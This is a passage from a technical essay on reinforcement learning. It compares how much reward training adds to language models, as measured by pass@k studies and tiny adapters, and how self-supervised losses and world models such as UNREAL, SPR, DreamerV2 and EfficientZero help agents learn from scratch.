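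The size of the improvement is less clear. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 76% when they compare the two training methods, but their table of results from training on harder problems lists 88.2% for the same untrained model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Measured from 76%, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters raised accuracy by 15 points and supervised fine-tuning raised it by 7. Measured from 88.2%, reinforcement learning raised it by about 3 points and supervised fine-tuning lowered it. Reinforcement learning does better either way, but a 3-point gain is much less surprising than a 15-point gain.

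The harder benchmarks are better evidence, because the untrained model leaves more room for improvement:

| Trained parameters (7B model) | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters produced two thirds of the average gain from full training. The first and last rows come from another group's evaluation, so small differences in scoring may affect the comparison.

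The choice of model also matters a lot. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They suggest that Qwen may have met similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main experiment because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A rank-1 adapter was still enough for Llama, but no comparable result exists for Llama with 13 parameters.

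### Selecting a behaviour and teaching one

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already contains the mathematical knowledge and training only has to change its style, for example towards longer solutions. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any box in it contained the right answer, scores rose on every benchmark, including for the untrained model. This suggests that part of what looks like better reasoning after a short training run is better presentation. Presentation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Thinking Machines also saw models begin to backtrack and check their own work, whether it trained a small adapter or every weight.

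We can calculate how far a model has to change to succeed every time. Suppose it solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Among all the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the original keeps the correct solutions in their old proportions and drops the rest:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{p(x)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = -\log_2 p(x).$$

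A pass rate of one in eight corresponds to a distance of 3 bits. A network that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is about 8,300 bits from one particular 500-token solution. Accepting a billion billion solutions would reduce that distance by only 60 bits.

These distances are for a single problem, but one change to a model can improve its answers to many problems. If one in eight of a model's attempts is careful, whatever the problem, then making every attempt careful helps on every problem. This is how 208 bits could raise accuracy on thousands of problems.

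The adapter experiments show that a small update can select behaviour that the base model nearly has. They don't show that reward could teach the behaviour from scratch, because every run began with a model that could already solve many of the problems. Under GRPO, a model that never succeeds gets no signal from its verdicts, whatever the size of the adapter. Developers therefore often add "mid-training" (further next-token training on material close to the task) before training on rewards.

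### Does reward add abilities that the base model lacks?

If reinforcement learning only selects, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For one problem with pass rate $p$, the chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A problem with a pass rate of 1% has a 1% chance of being solved in one attempt and a 92% chance in 256.

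Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

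A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same for programs, which are much harder to guess because they have to pass a set of tests.

They also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems. A comparison with distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, is more convincing. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect when a model solves a broader range of problems.

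The best-known reply is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

Longer training can also do the reverse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, going from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 raised average first-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain this with the derivative of pass@k, which shows how much a small rise in the pass rate is worth:

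$$\frac{\partial\, \text{pass@}k}{\partial p} = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At $k = 256$ and a pass rate of one in eight, this is almost zero. Most updates in ordinary training come from problems that the model has solved at least once in eight attempts. These updates barely improve pass@256, but they concentrate probability on the solutions the model already prefers, so rarer ones can disappear.

A fall in pass@256 can hide new successes. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, though the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems. They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, making those attempts less likely. GRPO would have given these attempts an advantage of zero. On two difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

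This is good evidence that gains can occur even when the total falls, but weaker evidence of new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. The gains from Chen and colleagues' final method are also small at 256 attempts. It matched the base model on one benchmark and beat it by less than half a point on two others. Its 10-point lead on the AIME 2025 competition amounts to three problems out of 30. The method mainly avoided losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes most of its own method's advantage to continuing to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

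Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a much larger gain by alternating reinforcement learning with training on a teacher's solutions. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then ran three cycles. In each cycle, a model trained on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit, then went back to reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Despite the paper's title, the result fits Yue and colleagues' view fairly well, because the new material came from the teacher.

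The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an early pretraining checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When the same checkpoint first went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. However, with only 32 attempts, making rare solutions more common would also raise pass@32.

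Studies of the models' internal activity have had mixed results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in the solutions of a 1-billion-parameter model and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, although the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was near zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. The findings are compatible because a model can gain some features without getting better at representing one type of arithmetic error.

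Much of the dispute also depends on what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost never include a success. If training raises the probability per step to 0.98, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

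Reinforcement learning with so few bits only works if the base model can already take each of the steps. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested this with synthetic data and found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only when the base model had the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities may depend on the state of the base model, which fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no. Reward can make a model reliable enough at familiar steps to solve problems it practically never solved before. None of these experiments shows a right-or-wrong reward teaching a model a step it had no way to take.

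### Depth and breadth

In the Oxford AIGI essay where he estimated the bits per token, Toby Ord asks how such a poor source of information can produce such strong models. His "best guess" is that reinforcement learning gains depth in the trained tasks but sacrifices breadth. DeepMind's early agents became far better than people at Go and at many Atari games, but learning one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another. Next-token training, by contrast, gave models some ability in nearly every subject that people have written about.

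Ord predicts that as developers shift computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, models will gain fewer abilities that nobody trained them for. Each new model would improve on the tasks its developers chose, and a higher benchmark score would be weaker evidence of how well it performs on other tasks. This follows if reward bits are valuable because they concern only the goal, since they would contain little information about other goals.

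The experiments above barely test the prediction. Morris and colleagues found that their small adapters also worked on other mathematics benchmarks, but these are similar to the training problems. They caution that the results may not extend to science or creative writing.

Pretraining's breadth may also come more from the variety of its data than from the number of bits. If so, developers could recover some breadth by rewarding models on many different tasks. If every new task took 90,000 attempts, as GSM8K did in the 13-parameter experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would cover about 59 tasks. Tasks that benefit from the same change would need fewer attempts, and tasks with very low pass rates would need many more.

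## How do self-supervised losses help agents that learn from scratch?

Training with reward works on language models largely because pretraining has already taught them most of the steps they need. An agent that learns a video game from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn both to interpret the images and to play. Reward alone can teach it both, but slowly. Self-supervised losses help by training the agent's representation on every time step, whether or not it earned a reward.

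Shelhamer and colleagues tested how much of the training time goes into learning the representation. They took agents that had learned Atari games, erased the policy and value output layers, kept the rest of each network and trained the agents again. The agents regained their old scores far faster than they had first reached them. This is an optimistic estimate of how much training time self-supervision could save, because the remaining features had been trained on reward and already suited the game.

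### Controlling pixels and predicting rewards

UNREAL, the agent that Jaderberg and colleagues built in 2016, passes each image through convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and then through an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. The LSTM feeds the policy and value outputs. A3C, a policy-gradient method, trains the whole network on reward. The agent also stores its latest 2,000 steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it with three auxiliary losses.

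The most unusual of the three is pixel control. It divides the middle of the image into 400 cells of 4 by 4 pixels and gives each cell $c$ its own reward, which is the average change in the cell's pixels since the previous frame. An extra output then estimates $Q^{(c)}(s,a)$, the total future change in the cell if the agent takes action $a$ and afterwards does whatever changes that cell most. The loss is

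$$L^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R^{(c)}_{t:t+n} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q^{(c)}(s_{t+n},a';\theta^-) - Q^{(c)}(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $R^{(c)}_{t:t+n}$ is the discounted change over the next $n$ steps and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters. To estimate $Q^{(c)}$ well, the network has to learn how its actions move things on the screen. The loss trains both the convolutional layers and the LSTM.

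Pixel control is an auxiliary loss rather than a proxy reward, even though it uses rewards, because the policy that chooses actions in the game receives no reward for changing pixels. The 400 pixel-changing policies never choose the actions taken in the game.

In reward prediction, the network takes three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as negative, zero or positive. This loss trains only the convolutional layers. Rewards are rare, so half of the training samples are chosen to have a nonzero reward. This oversampling would distort a value estimate, but it is harmless here because the agent never acts on the predictions. The remaining loss, value replay, repeats the usual training of the value estimate on stored steps. Reward prediction and value replay depend on rewards, so only pixel control gives the network much to learn before the agent finds its first reward.

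Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D mazes and arenas. A3C averaged 54% of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87%, while the median rose from 45% to 92%. The paper's description of the gain as more than double is true only of the median. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in a tenth as many steps. These figures come from the best three runs in a search over training settings, so they describe well-tuned agents, though UNREAL was also less sensitive to the settings. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score with a median of 250%, ahead of A3C and the best earlier agent.

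The choice of target mattered a great deal. On three Labyrinth maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler losses, reconstructing the current image and predicting how the pixels would change. Pixel control worked best, followed by predicting changes. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than A3C reached without any auxiliary loss. They explain that reconstruction focuses the network on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that bring rewards are rarely in view. Many of Labyrinth's walls and floors also shimmer and pulse, which probably makes this worse.

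### Cheaper targets on Atari

Shelhamer and colleagues chose tasks that don't require the network to produce an image. In one, they replaced a frame in a short sequence with a frame from a nearby moment, and the network had to identify the replacement. In another, called inverse dynamics, the network had to infer which actions the agent had taken between frames. They also used reward prediction, much as UNREAL does.

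In one study, researchers first trained networks on 100,000 steps of random play in each of six Atari games, then replaced the output layers and trained on reward alone. Any difference from a randomly initialised agent therefore had to come from the initial weights. Pretraining with all three self-supervised targets together made agents learn faster. Their data efficiency, measured by the area under the learning curve, was 1.3 times the baseline's over the full 60 million updates and 2.7 times over the first 10 million. Pretraining made little difference to final scores, which were between 99% and 111% of the baseline's.

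Single targets were less reliable than combined ones. Training the agent to find the swapped frame cut its final score in Breakout to 37% of the baseline's, although it helped slightly in three other games. Adding a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, cut the final score to 51% of the baseline's in BeamRider and 62% in Breakout, with a small gain in Space Invaders. Combining targets seems to protect against a bad one, which is useful because no single target was best in every game.

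Training on the auxiliary losses and the reward at the same time avoids the main weakness of pretraining on random play, because the training images change as the agent improves. In Pong, the only game where Shelhamer and colleagues compared the two approaches, joint training matched or beat pretraining for every auxiliary loss. Inverse dynamics failed as pretraining but helped when trained alongside the reward.

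### Matching two views of the same image

By 2020, researchers working on images had found that networks learn good features by recognising two altered versions of the same picture. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, brought this to reinforcement learning. The agent's input is a short stack of consecutive frames. CURL cuts two random crops from the stack, using the same position in every frame, and turns one into a feature vector $q$ and the other into a vector $k_+$. Crops from other moments of play provide vectors $k_1, k_2, \dots$ that don't match. The loss is

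$$L_{\text{CURL}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)},$$

where $W$ is a matrix that the network learns. This is the log loss for picking the matching crop out of the line-up. With 128 candidates, a network that guesses has a loss of 7 bits. Losses of this type are contrastive, because the network learns by contrasting a match with non-matches.

The policy and the contrastive loss use the same encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. The reinforcement learning loss and the contrastive loss both train this encoder, which produces $q$. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the other vectors used in the contrastive loss.

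CURL's results looked strong on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that the agent controls from images. After 100,000 steps, its median score over six tasks was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, the best-known agent with a world model at the time. On a walking task, adding CURL to a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised its score from 42 to 403. An agent given the robot's exact physical state instead of images scored 891.

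CURL's results on Atari 100k were less impressive. This benchmark allows 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale every score so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. For this benchmark, Srinivas and colleagues added CURL's contrastive loss to a version of the Rainbow algorithm tuned to learn from little data. The median score was 0.175, compared with 0.161 for the same version of Rainbow without the loss.

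CURL also makes two changes at once, adding a contrastive loss and training the agent on cropped images. Cropping alone makes it harder for a network to memorise exact pixel positions. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) reports that follow-up work suggests most of CURL's benefit came from altering the images. DrQ, which alters the images but has no contrastive loss, reached a median of 0.268 on Atari 100k. CURL's scores are therefore weaker evidence for self-supervision than they first appear.

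### Predicting future features

Schwarzer and colleagues wanted the agent to learn how its actions change the game without having to draw the result. Their method, SPR, encodes the current image as a feature vector $z_t = f(o_t)$. A transition model $h$ then predicts the features of the following images from the actions that the agent took:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = h(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \dots$$

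The targets are the features $\tilde z_{t+k}$ that a target encoder computes from the images that actually followed. After passing both vectors through small extra layers, SPR compares their directions:

$$L_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\hat y_{t+k}\cdot \tilde y_{t+k}}{\lVert\hat y_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde y_{t+k}\rVert},$$

where $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ are the outputs of those layers. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The total loss is the reinforcement-learning loss plus twice $L_{\text{SPR}}$. Both losses train the encoder and the first layer after it, so the part of the network that they share includes most of its parameters.

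| Method on Atari 100k | Self-supervised loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-efficient Rainbow | None | 0.161 | 0.285 |
| CURL | Match two crops | 0.175 | 0.381 |
| DrQ (altered images) | None | 0.268 | 0.357 |
| Rainbow with SPR's settings and altered images | None | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| SPR | Predict features 5 steps ahead | 0.415 | 0.704 |

SPR's median is 55% higher than that of DrQ, the previous best. Against a Rainbow agent with the same settings and altered images, which is a fairer comparison, SPR's median is 20% higher and its mean is 47% higher. These gains are still substantial and, unlike CURL's, isolate the effect of the self-supervised loss.

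Predicting several steps ahead was important. When Schwarzer and colleagues had the agent predict only one step ahead, its median score across games was 0.301, and when it matched features of the current image alone, the median was 0.271. Both medians are below the 0.346 of the agent with no self-supervised loss, although both means were higher than that agent's. They warn that a handful of games determine the median, so small differences in it mean little.

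### Why don't the features become constant?

SPR can minimize its loss with features that contain no information about the game, a problem researchers call representational collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same feature vector and the transition model always returns that vector, all five cosine similarities are 1 and the loss is $-5$, the lowest value it can take.

Giving every image the same features doesn't minimize CURL's loss, because all candidates then get the same score and the network can only guess which one matches. It doesn't minimize a reconstruction loss either, because different images can't be reconstructed from the same vector. Self-prediction is vulnerable to this solution because the network produces both the prediction and the target, so training can make them agree by changing the target.

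The usual remedy is a stopped gradient, which means that training treats the target as a fixed number. A very small example shows why this helps. Let the observation be a single number $x_t$, let the feature be $wx_t$, and let the network predict the next feature by multiplying the current one by $p$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p\,w x_t - w x_{t+1})^2\right] = w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[(p x_t - x_{t+1})^2\right].$$

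If the gradient flows through both the prediction and the target, its component for $w$ is

$$2w\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p x_t - x_{t+1})^2\right].$$

Unless the next observation is perfectly predictable, the average here is positive, so gradient descent shrinks $w$ towards zero and the feature disappears. If training treats the target $wx_{t+1}$ as fixed, the component for $w$ becomes

$$2wp\,\mathbb{E}\left[x_t(p x_t - x_{t+1})\right].$$

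With the best possible $p$, the prediction error is uncorrelated with $x_t$, so this average is zero and $w$ does not change. Constant features would still minimise the loss, but gradient descent no longer moves the network towards them.

The example assumes that the predictor always keeps up with the encoder. A target network makes this easier. It is a second copy of the encoder whose parameters $\theta_m$ follow those of the trained encoder, $\theta_o$, with a delay:

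$$\theta_m \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_m + (1-\tau)\,\theta_o.$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the current encoder, so the targets change slowly. CURL updates its slow copy by the same rule.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed these protections from SPR one at a time. When they let the gradient flow through the targets, the median fell from 0.415 to 0.278, below the score of the agent with no self-supervised loss. When they kept the separate targets but compared vectors by raw distance instead of cosine similarity, the median fell to 0.040, only slightly better than random play. A network can reduce its error under raw distance just by making all its features smaller, but this doesn't change cosine similarity, which depends only on direction.

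The delay mattered less. With altered images, SPR worked best at $\tau = 0$, where the target network is the current encoder with its gradient stopped. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the reward also helps keep SPR's features from becoming constant, because an agent can't estimate the value of different situations from constant features. Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment without the reward, and its results support this explanation.

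### Pretraining without rewards

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained encoders on recorded Atari play with no rewards, then let each agent play for 100,000 steps with rewards. Their method, SGI, combines three losses:

- SPR's prediction of future features
- inverse dynamics
- a goal-reaching task, in which the network estimates how well each action leads towards a randomly chosen feature vector

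Without pretraining, the median score was 0.343. Pretraining on self-prediction alone reduced it to 0.009. The representation had collapsed, with nearly identical features for different images, although the method used a target network and cosine similarity. Pretraining on inverse dynamics alone raised the median to 0.411, adding self-prediction raised it to 0.629, and using all three losses raised it to 0.679. Inverse dynamics prevents collapse because features that are the same for every image cannot be used to predict which action the agent took.

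The score of 0.009 may overstate the damage from collapse. During the reward stage, Schwarzer and colleagues trained the pretrained layers at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, so collapsed features had little chance to recover. The low rate normally helps. With the full SGI method, the median was only 0.429 at the ordinary rate and 0.499 with the encoder frozen. Early updates from the reward, made before the agent has learned much about the game, apparently overwrite good features.

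Varied features alone are not enough for a good score. A contrastive method called ATC produced more varied features than SGI from the same recordings, but its median score was only 0.204.

The benefit also depended on which agent was recorded. Recordings of random play left the median roughly unchanged at 0.326, though the mean rose from 0.565 to 0.888. Recordings of a curiosity-driven agent gave a median of 0.456. The best results came from recordings of agents that had themselves trained on the game's rewards. SGI did not use those rewards, but the recordings covered the parts of the game that a reward-seeking agent visits. Training a network only to imitate the recorded actions, and then training it on rewards, gave a median of 0.548. Part of the 0.679 may therefore reflect the skill of the recorded agents.

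Pretraining also made larger networks useful. With the small three-layer encoder common in Atari research, SGI scored 0.423, barely above the 0.415 of SPR, which is roughly the same agent without pretraining. The 0.679 came from a deeper encoder, and a still larger one pretrained on twice as many recorded steps reached 0.753. Larger encoders performed poorly without pretraining, as one would expect if rewards supply too little information to train a large network in two hours of play.

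### Training inside a world model

SPR throws away its transition model after training and keeps the features. The Dreamer agents instead use such a model as a substitute for the game. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe the second version, DreamerV2, which repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays the game and stores the images, actions and rewards.
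2. A world model trains on the stored sequences.
3. The policy practises on sequences that the world model generates.

The world model has a memory $h_t$, which it updates from the previous state and action. From the memory alone, it predicts a set of discrete features $z_t$. It then looks at the real image $x_t$ and computes the features again. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, it reconstructs the image, predicts the reward $r_t$ and predicts whether the episode continues, $c_t$. The loss adds up the errors:

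$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \underbrace{-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t,z_t)}_{\text{image}} \underbrace{-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t,z_t)}_{\text{reward}} \underbrace{-\ln p(c_t \mid h_t,z_t)}_{\text{continuation}} + \beta\, \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{features with and without the image}}\right].$$

The last term measures how much the image changed the model's prediction of its own features. Reducing this term makes the model better at predicting ahead without images, which it has to do when the policy trains.

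To practise, the policy starts from a state the agent actually visited and picks an action. The world model predicts the next features and reward, the policy picks another action, and so on for a total of 15 steps. A critic network estimates the rewards that would follow the last step. On Atari, an ordinary policy gradient then updates the policy. The world model doesn't generate images at this stage, so one GPU can run 2,500 of these sequences at once.

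The policy takes the world model's features as input but doesn't train them. This is a stricter separation than in UNREAL or SPR, where the reward and the auxiliary loss both train the same encoder.

Over one training run, DreamerV2 received 50 million images from the game and practised on 468 billion imagined states. The imagined states add no information beyond what the world model learned from the real images, but they give the policy far more practice from the same experience. With 200 million frames of each of 55 games, DreamerV2 reached a median score of 2.15 on a scale where a human player scores 1. Rainbow, which learns from reward without a world model, reached 1.47.

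### Which signal builds the representation?

The world model trains on both images and rewards, so either could be responsible for its features. Hafner and colleagues tested this by stopping one gradient at a time. When they stopped the reward gradient, the reward predictor still learned to predict rewards from the features, and the policy still trained on those predictions, but rewards could no longer change the features. When they stopped the image gradient, the decoder still learned to reconstruct images from the features, but its errors could no longer change them. The experiment used a slightly earlier version of the agent, so the score with both gradients is lower than the one above.

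| DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games | Median (human = 1) | Mean, capped at the human world record | Games compared with the full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 0.25 | |
| Rewards don't shape features | 1.68 | 0.24 | 15 better, 22 worse, 18 tied |
| Images don't shape features | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 better, 51 worse, 1 tied |

An agent whose features came almost entirely from images played about as well as the full agent. Without the image gradient, it played barely better than random. This is the most direct evidence that self-supervision can build nearly the whole representation, with reward training only how the agent uses it.

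Rewards can still build good features, since Rainbow learns its features from reward and plays well. The image gradient is hard to replace in DreamerV2 because the policy and critic never train the encoder. Without that gradient, the encoder learns only from predicting the immediate reward and the end of the episode, and from the term that makes features predictable. Constant features reduce that last term to zero, so the agent's features may have collapsed, as SPR's do when its protections are removed. Hafner and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

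In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from a wider range of environments. This time they stopped either the gradients from both reward and value prediction or the gradient from reconstruction. Performance again depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 also protects directly against collapse by ignoring the predictability terms whenever they fall below 1.44 bits. Below that threshold, the model gains nothing by making its features easier to predict, so training can focus on the images and rewards.

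Reconstruction seems to have gone from a harmful target in 2016 to the most important one in 2020. One likely reason is that reconstruction competed with the policy for the capacity of a small shared network in the early experiments, whereas DreamerV2's world model has 20 million parameters and its policy has a separate one million. Another is that Dreamer has to predict what follows each action, which requires more than copying the current image. Nobody has tested these explanations directly against each other. Reconstruction also still has its old weakness of neglecting small but important details. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so the reconstruction loss hardly changes if the model leaves it out.

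DreamerV3 used such features to learn from very sparse rewards in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated 3D world. A player has to obtain a series of 12 items to get a diamond, for example by gathering wood and crafting better and better tools. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and the agent gets rewards only for these milestones. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, with no human examples and with the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. The best of the other algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, the tool a player needs to mine the diamond. The experiment used a version of the game in which blocks are easier to break, because an agent that picks its actions at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

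If most of the representation comes from images, much of the training could happen before the agent plays. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their world model learned mainly from videos without action labels and needed only a small amount of data to learn what each action does. The policy then trained inside the model and obtained diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the real game. Unlike DreamerV3, this agent did not learn from scratch, because its data came from recorded human play.

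### World models that ignore the image

MuZero, a DeepMind agent for board games and Atari, has a world model that never reconstructs an image. Its model turns the observation into a hidden state and predicts how that state will change with each action. From every predicted state, it estimates the reward, the value and the policy:

$$L_{\text{MuZero}} = \sum_k \left(\ell^{\text{reward}}_k + \ell^{\text{value}}_k + \ell^{\text{policy}}_k\right).$$

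MuZero learns to predict the game's rewards, a value computed from later rewards and estimates, and a policy produced by searching through possible future moves. These targets all concern the task, so they don't train MuZero to represent irrelevant details such as wallpaper. But until MuZero finds a reward in a game, the targets contain almost no information about how the game works.

MuZero's success shows that an agent with enough experience can learn a world model without self-supervision. In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, the original MuZero used 20 billion Atari frames and 80 days of accelerator time, while DreamerV2 used 200 million frames and 10 days. A variant of MuZero that reuses old experience also uses 200 million frames, but still takes 80 days. DreamerV3 later outscored MuZero on Atari with 200 million frames.

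In 2020, Schwarzer and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew whether a model like MuZero's could work with very little data, or whether a loss like SPR's would help it. A year later, Ye, Liu and colleagues answered both questions with EfficientZero, in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). They kept MuZero's three targets and added a consistency loss. After the model predicts the next hidden state, the loss compares it with the state that the encoder computes from the real next image, with the gradient stopped on the real one:

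$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

EfficientZero's consistency loss is essentially SPR's loss inside a model that the agent also uses for planning. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's median score was above the human level. Ye and colleagues made two other changes to MuZero, but removing the consistency loss reduced performance the most. Hafner and colleagues note that EfficientZero also resets levels early to get more varied data, which makes its scores hard to compare with Dreamer's.

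Dreamer, MuZero and EfficientZero are trained to keep different information from an image. Dreamer's reconstruction loss favors whatever covers many pixels. MuZero's reward, value and policy targets favor what matters for the score, and EfficientZero adds a consistency loss that favors what the model can predict. Reward, value and policy targets are enough when experience is plentiful, but the agents that did best with scarce experience also had a self-supervised target.

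### Turning the goal into a self-supervised target

In all of these methods, reward still determines what the agent tries to do. Contrastive reinforcement learning doesn't use reward in training. Instead, the agent receives a goal, such as a position in a maze, and has to learn how to reach it.

The method relies on the fact that every episode reaches some state, even if it is not the one the agent was sent to. Suppose the agent was in state $s$, took action $a$ and later arrived at $g_+$. Then $(s,a)$ is an example of how to get to $g_+$. States from other episodes provide alternatives $g_1, g_2, \dots$, and the network learns to pick out the one that really followed:

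$$L = -\log \frac{\exp f(s,a,g_+)}{\exp f(s,a,g_+) + \sum_i \exp f(s,a,g_i)}.$$

The score $f$ is high when the feature vector for $(s,a)$ is close to the one for the goal. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal. Identifying the right state among 512 candidates provides up to 9 bits, and each stored step can serve as an example, whereas a success-or-failure reward provides at most 1 bit per episode.

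CURL's loss has the same form but only shapes the features. Here, the policy learns to maximise the score from the loss, so the self-supervised objective serves as the reward.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) used this method to test whether more training signal supports larger networks. Most reinforcement-learning agents have networks of about two to five layers, while Wang and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024. The agents learned without demonstrations or rewards. Across simulated walking and object-handling tasks, greater depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper networks also beat other goal-reaching methods. Some of the deeper agents moved in quite different ways from the shallow ones, rather than just repeating the same behaviour a little more reliably.

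The larger improvement factors can mislead, because a method that succeeds 1% of the time can improve fifty-fold and still fail half the time. The result is consistent with SGI's, where larger encoders helped only after self-supervised pretraining. Together they support LeCun's argument that reward alone provides too little information for large networks. Neither result shows that depth would help as much with an ordinary reward. Contrastive reinforcement learning also requires someone to specify the goal as a state to reach. That is easy for a position in a maze, but harder for getting the highest score in a game, where nobody can say in advance what the final state should look like.

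## How is reward supplemented when training language models?

Game-playing agents often train on rewards and self-supervised losses at the same time. A language model does most of its self-supervised training first, on trillions of tokens of text, and trains on rewards only once it has some useful behaviour. Even then, it often solves hard problems so rarely that right-or-wrong rewards provide almost no information.

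Mid-training aims to raise the pass rate until rewards become informative, usually through more next-token training on material close to the task, such as worked solutions. Suppose it raises the pass rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. In groups of 16 attempts, the share with at least one success rises from 0.16% to 15%, so GRPO can learn from about 90 times as many groups. The model still fails 99% of the time, so a test that allows one attempt would barely show the improvement. Researchers therefore often judge mid-training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

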